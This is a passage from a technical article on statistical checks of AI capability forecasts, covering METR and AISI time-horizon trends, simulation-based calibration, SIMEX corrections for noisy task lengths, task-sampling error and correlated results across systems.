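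The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the S-curve, which has three adjustable constants instead of two. Ge and colleagues chose those constants to minimise this error, while METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes also depend mostly on the longest horizons.

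Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say that they judged every fit in-sample, on the results used to draw the curve, and that METR did the same. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and call for a comparison once more data are available.

Some of those data now exist. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, with a horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite. Even if all of the curve's error fell on GPT-5, the curve would be below 158 minutes on that date. It would have been lower still at the inflection point, so its ceiling must be less than twice 158 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. On METR's enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, and raising the limit on the ceiling in proportion gives 8.2 hours.

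Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 1.5 times the adjusted ceiling, a gap that measurement error could explain for a single system. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR later put at 16 hours or more, is at about twice the ceiling. Together, the two results are strong evidence against this curve, but they provide little evidence for or against a ceiling of, for example, 100 hours.

The more elaborate alternative separates a system's basic ability from its skill at reasoning, meaning training to work through a problem step by step before answering:

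$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

In the favoured version, $b$ and $r$ are both S-curves, and the reasoning term applies only to systems with this training. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Because the two parts multiply, a new technology can keep the total climbing steeply while an older one levels off, but on this view exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified product of evenly spaced S-curves, that growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows step by step after it, and ends soon after the last.

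Measurements up to mid-2026 cannot show whether this version is better than METR's. Ge and colleagues find that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If Claude Opus 4.6 was far above METR's exponential in February, it was also far above this version's curve. The two curves separate only after July, when the leading systems were already near or beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

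Ge and colleagues gave the inflection points as single dates and did not test simulated intervals on later systems. Splitting the systems by release date would have been difficult because holding out the four released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave only 11 in the fit. At most three of those 11 had training in reasoning, which is too few to locate the bend in a reasoning curve.

### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

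Forecasters can also estimate a new system's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks before METR measures it. Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index in December 2025, according to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. The index explained 92% of the variance in the horizons METR had already measured. The table compares three of Epoch's predictions with METR's estimates as of March 2026.

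| System | Predicted from the index | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

Of the three systems, the one predicted to rank first came last. All three errors are smaller than a factor of two, so they are no larger than METR's usual error bars, but they are large enough to change the ranking. A high correlation does not prevent this, because it is calculated across systems whose horizons range from seconds to hours, and a factor of two is small compared with that range.

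In February 2026, a forecaster tried a similar method, combining ten benchmarks into one scale of ability and using eight systems from 2025 to convert ability into a horizon. The forecast put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because Opus scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster doubted this result, suspecting that the companies had published only their more flattering scores, and instead guessed horizons of 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 hours for Codex.

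Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Adding this one system to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of a harder version of SWE-bench. The new fit put Gemini 3.1 Pro first, at 11 hours, and Codex slightly ahead of Opus. METR later measured about 12 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex, so the update had reversed the correct order of those two systems.

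One pair of systems cannot show that the first fit was better, since it may have been right by luck. The larger problem is that the forecast gave only single numbers, so readers could not see how easily one more system could reverse the ranking. If the data could not separate Opus from Codex, simulating over the uncertainty in the benchmark difficulties would have given them overlapping ranges.

### The cyber trend that AISI revised

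The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks these systems can complete. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained targets. AISI reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second.

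Two more systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. AISI had estimated both trends before testing the two systems, so this is a real comparison with later results. But AISI describes its exponential curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction.

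AISI simulated some of the uncertainty. It resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times to draw a band around each system's horizon. It also refitted the trend leaving out one system at a time, and the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The bands show how precisely AISI measured each system, and the refits show that no single system determined the slope, but neither gives the range in which the next system should land if the trend continues.

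AISI's token limit is unlikely to have created the jump. Each system gets only 2.5 million tokens per task, which lowers the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones. The small number of long tasks is a more serious concern. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and few of those have timed human attempts. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If these six happen to be easy for AI systems, the horizon estimates for both systems are too long.

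Other task suites also show rapid growth, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is specific to AISI's tasks. On METR's software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to a separate set of cybersecurity tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures support a faster pace after 2024, but they do not show how surprising the two newest systems were.

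AISI could simulate new systems that follow the 4.7-month trend, using the same tasks and token limit. Suppose the trend gave a new system a 50% chance of mastering each of the six long tasks. It would master all six less than 2% of the time if the tasks were independent, but half the time if they shared one source of difficulty, so that a system mastered either all or none. The strength of the evidence against the trend therefore depends on how correlated results on the long tasks are.

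## Testing the check on synthetic data with a known answer

A check on a forecast can raise a false alarm by rejecting a trend that continued, or it can miss a real change. An analyst can't count these errors on the real record, because nobody knows for certain whether the underlying trend changed. With artificial records, the analyst sets the trend and so knows the right verdict. To test the check, the analyst generates many such records, runs the whole procedure on each, and counts the wrong verdicts.

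In the example of eight systems, such a test would reveal the error if a forecaster treated the fitted line and scatter as exact. The forecaster's check would raise false alarms on 23% of artificial records in which the trend continues, instead of 5%. Estimating the false alarm rate precisely requires many records. An estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 records and 0.7 with 1,000.

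### Simulation-based calibration

Before testing the verdicts, a Bayesian analyst can test the fit with simulation-based calibration. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the form now in use. The procedure has five steps for an evaluation trend.

1. Draw a "true" intercept, slope and scatter from the prior.
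2. Simulate an evaluation record from these values, in the same way as replicated data.
3. Fit the statistical model to the artificial record and take, for example, 999 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 999 drawn slopes are lower than the true one. This count, from 0 to 999, is the rank of the true slope.
5. Repeat with new true values, perhaps 1,000 times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

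With $L$ posterior draws $b_1, \dots, b_L$, the rank of the true slope $\tilde b$ is

$$r = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[b_l < \tilde b]$$

If the computation is correct, the true slope and the posterior draws come from the same distribution given the artificial record, so the true slope is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to $L$ among the draws. If the ranks are uniform, 90% posterior intervals contain the true slope in 90% of the artificial records.

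Talts and colleagues point out that a single artificial record would be a poor test. A correct program will sometimes miss the true slope by two standard errors because of how the simulated systems happened to scatter. On the same record, a faulty program that made every interval ten times too wide would pass.

Analysts read the histogram as they do with PIT values, so a U shape usually means that the posteriors are too narrow. If high ranks are too common, the estimated slopes tend to be too low. Spikes at both ends can also arise when successive posterior draws resemble each other, as they often do in Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. Analysts remove this artefact by keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

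In one experiment, Talts and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets for a simple linear regression. A fast approximation called automatic differentiation variational inference greatly underestimated the slope, while a sampling method gave uniform ranks. With an AI trend, the same error would make the doubling time look too long. A full check takes thousands of extra fits, which a computing cluster can run in parallel, but even a few simulations can reveal gross errors.

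Ranking only the parameters can miss a program that ignores the evaluation results and returns draws from the prior. The true slope also came from the prior, so its ranks are uniform and the program passes. To catch this fault, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, also rank quantities that depend on the data. They recommend the joint likelihood, the probability of the artificial record under a given set of parameters. The true parameters usually give the record a much higher likelihood than draws from the prior do, so their likelihood ranks cluster at the high end instead of being uniform.

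A correct posterior may still be uninformative. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, found uniform ranks for each parameter over 999 simulations, although the data could barely separate two of the parameters. It therefore treats the ranks as evidence about the software and each parameter's intervals, but not about how informative the data are.

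According to *Posterior SBC* (2025), a fitting method may fail only for a narrow range of parameters, and averaging over a wide prior can conceal the failure. This matters if the real data point to that range. For example, a prior that allows doubling times from 3 to 24 months might produce few simulated records with a doubling time near four months. *Posterior SBC* therefore concentrates the simulations on parameters that the real data make plausible.

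The same test also suits two-stage calculations such as METR's, which first estimates horizons and then fits a line to them. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) uses it to check whether uncertainty from the first stage carries over correctly into the second. In METR's calculation, independent errors in the horizons appear as scatter around the line, so the second stage partly accounts for them. But if the few long tasks are unusually easy, all the latest horizons rise together and tilt the line without adding much scatter. Simulations that redraw the difficulty of those tasks each time would show the resulting overconfidence as a U-shaped histogram. An analyst who uses no prior can do much the same by fixing a true slope and counting how often the 95% confidence interval contains it.

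Testing on synthetic data does not show whether the statistical model is true. If an analyst assumes a straight trend, every synthetic record will contain one, and a correct program will pass even if real progress is accelerating. Modrák and colleagues say that finding such a mismatch requires other tools, such as posterior predictive checks. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to adjust intervals as well as test them, but simulations from a wrong trend cannot give the right adjustment for real data.

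### How soon a check notices a change of pace

In a detection test, the analyst makes the forecaster's assumption false by simulating a trend that changes at a known date. The analyst then fits the statistical model to the systems released before the change and counts how often the check rejects the forecast.

In the running example, suppose the doubling time falls from six months to three after month 21, and a new system arrives every three months. The check estimates the change in slope at month 21 and rejects the trend if that change is significant at the 5% level, allowing for uncertainty in both the line and the scatter. For a straight line with normally distributed scatter, a formula gives the same rejection rates as a very large simulation.

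| Later systems | Time since the change | Detected if the doubling time falls to 3 months | Detected if it rises to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 months | 44% | 15% |
| 6 | 18 months | 88% | 35% |
| 12 | 3 years | More than 99% | 69% |

With three later systems, the check misses the acceleration more often than it detects it, so a pass at that stage is weak evidence that the trend has continued. The slowdown is harder to detect because a rise from six to twelve months changes the slope half as much as a fall from six to three.

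The detection rate also depends on the test statistic and the amount of scatter. If the analyst uses the mean error of the later systems instead of the change in slope, the check detects the acceleration 34% of the time with three systems, 68% with six and 92% with twelve. If the scatter around the trend were a full doubling instead of half of one, the slope statistic would detect the acceleration with six systems only about 35% of the time.

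These rates are optimistic in one respect, because the analyst knows in advance that any change will happen at month 21. Someone watching a real trend has to check many possible dates, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Fast detection with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues ran this kind of test on their method for combining benchmarks, treating the date of the change as unknown. A typical synthetic dataset has 600 systems and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. The systems' abilities rise in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old pace. Each system takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues discard scores near 0% or 100%, estimate abilities from the rest, and fit a line with one bend to the leading systems. They count an acceleration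 as detected if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by more than a chosen factor.

With moderate noise and all systems accelerating, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

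Ho and colleagues then simulated records without any acceleration, and the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method always detected it, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate further.

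Part of the problem is that a ratio of slopes doesn't account for uncertainty in the later slope. In the running example, even with no change of pace, the slope through three later systems is more than twice the earlier slope about 10% of the time. That rate is for a single, fixed date, and choosing the date that makes the bend look best raises it.

The speed of detection would not carry over to METR's chart either. At 60 systems a year, the simulation gains 15 systems in three months. METR's March 2026 analysis covered 20 systems released over about three years, so METR would need roughly two years to collect 15. The artificial systems were also less scattered. Ho and colleagues give an example noise level of 0.05 ability units, which their formula converts to about 0.27 doublings of the time horizon, around half the scatter in the running example. Their published equation also adds noise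 only to systems released before the acceleration. If the simulation did the same, the later systems had no noise, which would make the acceleration unrealistically easy to detect.

On real scores, the method placed a bend in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used. Given the false alarm rate, the bend alone would be modest evidence of acceleration. METR's horizons also point to an acceleration that year, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two records include many of the same systems.

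### Too few systems, too much alike

Many statistical models of AI progress rely on item response theory, whose standard methods come from exams with thousands of students. AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how this affects the estimates. They took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three common versions of the theory, and compared four estimation methods (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network) across 18,000 conditions.

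Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few systems or their abilities were not normally distributed. A forecaster may face both conditions at once, because splitting by release date leaves fewer systems to fit, and those often come in clusters from a few companies.

Tasks that systems rarely complete matter most to a forecast for later systems, but a small set of systems may be too few to estimate how difficult those tasks are. If 26 systems each make one independent run at a task, each with a 2% chance of success, there is a 59% chance that they all fail. The results then put no upper limit on the task's difficulty, so any finite estimate has to come from the prior or from the task's length.

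Clustered abilities cause a different problem. Suppose the systems form a weak group and a strong group with nothing in between, and every strong system solves a task that every weak system fails. The task's difficulty could lie almost anywhere in the gap. The estimated difficulty will depend largely on the ability distribution the analyst assumed, and so will the prediction for a new system whose ability falls in the gap.

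Researchers often test such estimates by refitting them to slightly different data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated task difficulties from 12 systems, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different system each time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark, so no single system determined the results. The difficulties could still be wrong, because any two refits share ten systems and a false assumption about abilities would affect them all.

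Larger samples can have the same weakness. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard to study MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It split them at random into two groups of 500, and the difficulties estimated from each group had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct systems, which came from 50 combinations of base family and size. Having near-copies of the same system in both groups raises the correlation.

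Synthetic data let the analyst measure the actual error because the true difficulties are known, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated systems are. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) varies the number of systems from 25 to 1,000 while keeping 100 tasks, which helps show how many systems an estimate needs. It draws abilities from a normal distribution and generates each response independently, so it cannot show how clusters of related systems would affect the error. A test for an AI trend should copy the real number of systems, their grouping by company and the correlation between runs.

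### Noise in the task lengths

Analysts sometimes know that their data contain errors but have no error-free version to compare them with. Barry faced this problem with task lengths in his March 2026 analysis for METR. Timed attempts vary between people, and tasks without a successful timed attempt have only a researcher's estimate. He calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

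Errors in estimated task length can inflate the measured horizons of the best systems. Evaluators are more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest listed times, so a system that solves them appears to handle longer work than it does. The errors also weaken the relationship between listed length and success, which flattens the fitted curve and tends to lower 80% horizons.

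Barry estimated the effect with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". This technique adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the result with no noise.

1. Assume a level of existing noise. Barry multiplied lengths by lognormal errors, whose logarithms have a variance of $0.78^2/n$ for a task with $n$ successful timed attempts and $1.05^2$ for an estimated task. He assumed no error for the very short tasks in the suite, which METR had timed differently.
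2. Add extra noise with $\lambda$ times that variance, create 200 noisy data sets at each value of $\lambda$, and estimate the horizons again.
3. Fit the curve

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{\beta\lambda}$$

where $h(0)$ is the original horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly noise raises it.

4. Set $\lambda = -1$, which removes the variance assumed in step 1. The corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-\beta}$.

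With the standard logistic curve, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose 9%. For systems released before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon was small.

The size of the drop depends on the curve. When all systems shared one slope, the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The shared-slope curve had started from a shorter horizon, so the two curves agreed much better after the correction than before. A Weibull curve gave 6 hours 49 minutes. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all these corrections assume the same noise, so any error in that assumption would affect them all.

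Barry cautioned that the level and form of the noise are uncertain, and that SIMEX extrapolates into a region where no data can exist. He also noted that, in his simulations, adding as much noise as he believed was already present sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. That range is compatible with a downward correction of anywhere from zero to 60%, which would put the horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours. With a local regression, the method failed for the 50% horizon because some of the noisy curves never crossed 50%. A simpler adjustment, capping every task at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

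The result also depends on the assumed shape of the extrapolation, as a case with a known answer shows. Suppose the true slope of a linear regression is 1, the true inputs have a variance of 1, and the measurement errors have a variance of 0.5. The noisy data give an average slope of 0.67, and adding the same amount of noise again lowers it to 0.50. Extending an exponential curve through these two values back to zero noise gives 0.89, so SIMEX corrects only two thirds of the error even though the analyst knows the noise level exactly. SIMEX may behave differently with METR's logistic curve, which an analyst could test by inventing true task lengths, adding errors, and checking whether SIMEX recovers the original horizons. Barry said he hoped to use simulations to study the problem further.

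The possible bias is large enough to matter when checking the trend against later systems. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 3.8 times what the 207-day trend predicted, but its corrected horizon is only 2.4 times the prediction. An analyst whose simulation treats the listed task lengths as exact would attribute the whole gap to faster progress or chance. To allow for the noise, the analyst should generate each run from a simulated true length and then estimate the horizon from the listed length, as METR has to do with real systems.

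## How the mix of tasks and the number of systems limit a check

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, although errors in task lengths can also distort a horizon. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families, and choosing different but similar tasks could often halve or double a system's horizon. The small number of later systems also limits how much a check can show.

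### The same tasks or new ones

An evaluator who measures a success rate of 60% may want to know how well the system does on those tasks, or how well it would do on similar tasks that nobody has written yet. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, because the benchmark's makers could have happened to choose easier or harder tasks.

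Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population and splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of runs per task, $x$ is the system's chance of success on a task, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run. If the tasks are fixed, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ drops out, because repeating the evaluation would use the same tasks.

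When GPT-5 is tested on tasks near its time horizon, the standard error is much larger for new tasks than for the same tasks run again. METR found that GPT-5 had mixed results, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, on only about a third of these tasks. The rest were split evenly between tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed. Suppose GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, and evaluators ran 30 tasks eight times each. The standard error of the average success rate would be 1.9 percentage points for the same 30 tasks and 7.7 points for 30 new ones. A thousand runs per task would nearly eliminate the error for the same tasks but lower the error for new tasks only to 7.5 points.

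Task families widen the interval further. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that its standard error was 1.88 times the value calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent, so they give about as much information as 700 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

To simulate results on the same tasks, the analyst uses what earlier results show about each task's difficulty, but simulating results on new tasks requires drawing new task families and tasks. Splitting systems by release date while keeping the same tasks tests only predictions about those tasks, although forecasters usually want to make claims about software work in general.

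An interval that allows for a new draw of tasks can hide a real difference between two results on the same tasks. In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations to different software and compared five systems on the original tasks under both set-ups. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, well inside the original interval of 4.2 to 18.1, which allowed for a new draw of tasks. But when METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better with the old software.

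The opposite mistake is to treat an interval for the same tasks as if it covered new ones. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls this the fixed-effect fallacy and uses the example of asking a language model to count items in random lists. An evaluator could test thousands of lists and report a very narrow interval, yet changing the wording of the request or the items in the list can change the success rate substantially.

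A trend compares systems with one another, so an error that raises all their horizons equally does not matter. Suppose a new draw of tasks can move each horizon by up to a factor of two in either direction, and the errors of two systems have a correlation of $r$ on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding factor for the ratio of their horizons is

$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

This is 2.7 if the errors are independent, 2 if $r$ is 0.5, and 1.4 if $r$ is 0.9. METR says the error bars for comparisons between systems are only a bit smaller, which would put the correlation slightly above 0.5.

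These calculations also assume that it is clear which tasks count as similar. METR describes the population of tasks its suite represents as not very well defined. Its designers mostly write tasks that systems cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Resampling the suite accounts for chance in the selection of tasks from the kinds it contains, but not for the kinds it leaves out.

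### The public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

METR's comparison of private and public tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect a system's result. Prompts and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. METR recalculated every system's 50% horizon without the public tasks. Most changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

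Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved one of the five tasks in every run. On the other four, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 raised them to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Because the suite has so few long tasks, these gains added almost five hours to the horizon.

The drop could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR also notes that RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, in which a system keeps improving a result, and that Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at these in general. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy a horizon based on a few long tasks can be.

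Whether Opus 4.6 fits the 207-day trend depends on the choice of tasks. Its horizon on all the tasks was slightly above the rough 95% range, which ended at 11.3 hours. On the private tasks alone, its horizon was about 2.3 times the prediction, well inside that range. A fair comparison would also recalculate the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, on the private tasks.

Both sets of tasks are reasonable, so an analyst has to choose between them before seeing the later results. Even then, the result of the check would apply only to the chosen mix. If optimisation is a larger share of real research than of the suite, excluding RE-Bench could make the horizon less representative of that research.

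### Five systems and no misses

Even with a perfect set of tasks, a handful of systems is too few to show whether a forecaster's intervals contain the stated share of results. Suppose a forecaster publishes 95% intervals that really contain only 70% of results. The chance that five independent results all fall inside is $0.7^5$, or 17%, compared with $0.95^5$, or 77%, for correct intervals. Five hits out of five therefore favour the correct intervals by a factor of about 4.6, which is useful but far from conclusive. At the usual one-sided 5% level, five hits are compatible with a true coverage as low as 55%.

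A single miss is also weak evidence against 95% intervals, because correct ones miss at least one of five results 23% of the time. Rejecting the intervals after two or more misses would wrongly reject correct ones only 2% of the time, but it would detect intervals with 70% coverage only 47% of the time. Detecting those at least 80% of the time takes 14 independent results, with rejection after three or more misses.

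The sizes of the errors carry more information than a count of misses. If the errors are normally distributed and the forecaster has understated their standard deviation, a test based on the sum of the squared errors detects the same fault 69% of the time with five systems, at a false alarm rate of 5%. This gain depends on the errors being normally distributed, and five results are too few to check that.

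### Results that err together

Results from later systems are rarely independent, because the systems share a fitted line and a set of tasks, and some come from the same company. Two of the three later systems in the one-year test of the 207-day trend were versions of Claude Opus. If Anthropic had found a training method that helps mainly on the kind of tasks in METR's suite, both models' horizons could have exceeded the forecast for that same reason.

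The table shows how dependence affects the five-system check. It assumes normal errors with the same correlation between every pair of systems.

| Result of the check | True coverage | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| No misses | 70% | 17% | 25% |
| Two or more misses | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| Two or more misses | 70% | 47% | 43% |

When systems' errors are correlated, faulty intervals more often pass the check without a miss, and correct intervals more often miss several systems at once. A result with no misses then favours the correct intervals by a factor of 3.3, compared with 4.6 when errors are independent. Five systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent systems.

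METR's data contain dependence that the standard curve does not explain. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec calculated correlations in the differences between each system's actual and predicted success rates. The correlations between systems formed blocks, in which groups of systems tended to do better or worse than the curve predicted on the same tasks, and the correlations between tasks also formed blocks.

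Ududec then tried a statistical model that divides a task into $n$ steps, all of which the system must complete well enough:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after completing all the earlier ones. The fitted version has separate effects for systems and tasks, and allows the sum to grow as a power of task length. Fitting this version removed the blocks between systems but not those between tasks. This suggests that some of the apparent similarity between systems came from the shape of METR's curve rather than from shared training. A simulation based on the standard curve still has to include correlations between systems and between tasks, or its range will be too narrow.

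Depending on one evaluator creates another common source of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a record of 62 selected systems and 71 quantitative results up to 12 August 2026. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%). Costa sums the squares of the sources' shares, a standard measure of concentration, and finds that the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally large sources.

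Even the 52 results aren't all separate measurements. The record includes 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52, and METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve. An error in that curve or in the long tasks would affect many results at once, and a check that uses only METR's horizons depends entirely on METR's methods. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint that describes the record as an audit sample, not a census, so the 73% doesn't apply to AI evaluation as a whole.

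### When the test changes between fit and check

A release-date split assumes that evaluators measured the earlier and later systems in the same way. This assumption failed when METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others. The new time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter, while those for o3 and GPT-5 were 29% and 55% longer. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although none of the systems had changed. The two estimates also use slightly different sets of systems.

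An analyst who fits a trend to horizons from the old suite and tests it on horizons from the new one can mistake the change of suite for faster progress. GPT-5's 55% increase alone is 0.63 doublings, more than the residual standard deviation of 0.5 in the eight-system example.

METR's March 2026 correction has the opposite effect, because it made the trend slightly less steep. If an analyst fits the trend to uncorrected horizons and tests it on later, corrected ones, steady progress can look like a slowdown. Both changes happened within about five weeks, so a check needs to record the suite and calculation method used for each horizon.

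Correcting individual questions can also cause jumps. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that systems ranked similarly on the new version but scores rose across the board.

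If every one of those errors made a correct answer count as wrong, a system that solves 60% of sound problems would have scored about 35% on the old version and 60% on the new one. A forecast of the old score would then appear to miss by 25 points even if AI had made no progress. A forecast of which system ranks first would be much less affected. Repairing the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would create the same difficulty, because it would also change what a given score means.

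### Linking METR's two versions

Analysts can connect two versions of a test if some systems have taken both. Costa did this for METR's suites with seven systems, using the line

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the new suite multiplies all horizons by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, it multiplies longer horizons by larger factors, which divides the doubling time by $\beta$. Costa estimated $\beta$ at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR measured.

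The interval excludes 1, but the apparent stretch depends on two versions of GPT-4, closely related systems at the short end of the scale. METR's January table also lists seven systems with horizons on both suites, and the same calculation on those figures gives a slope of 1.26. Costa retrieved METR's data in August, so the March correction may explain the difference. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope falls to 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5.

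Costa re-estimated the slope leaving out one system at a time, and it stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can't show whether the slope depends on the GPT-4 pair, because one of the two always remains in the fit. METR's table also has no systems with old horizons between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so it can't show whether the relationship is linear in that range.

Costa calculates that with seven systems, a slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of horizons. Costa acknowledges that the method also treats the old horizons as exact. Independent errors in those horizons would make the estimated slope too low, but the two suites share many tasks, so the errors are correlated and the direction of the bias is uncertain.

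The slope relating scores on two tests also depends on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 on a logit scale, the inverse of the S-shaped curve, and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst could describe the same data as a nearly uniform shift or as a twofold stretch. MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning, so no choice of scale can guarantee that the two tests measure the same ability.

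### What the remedies cost

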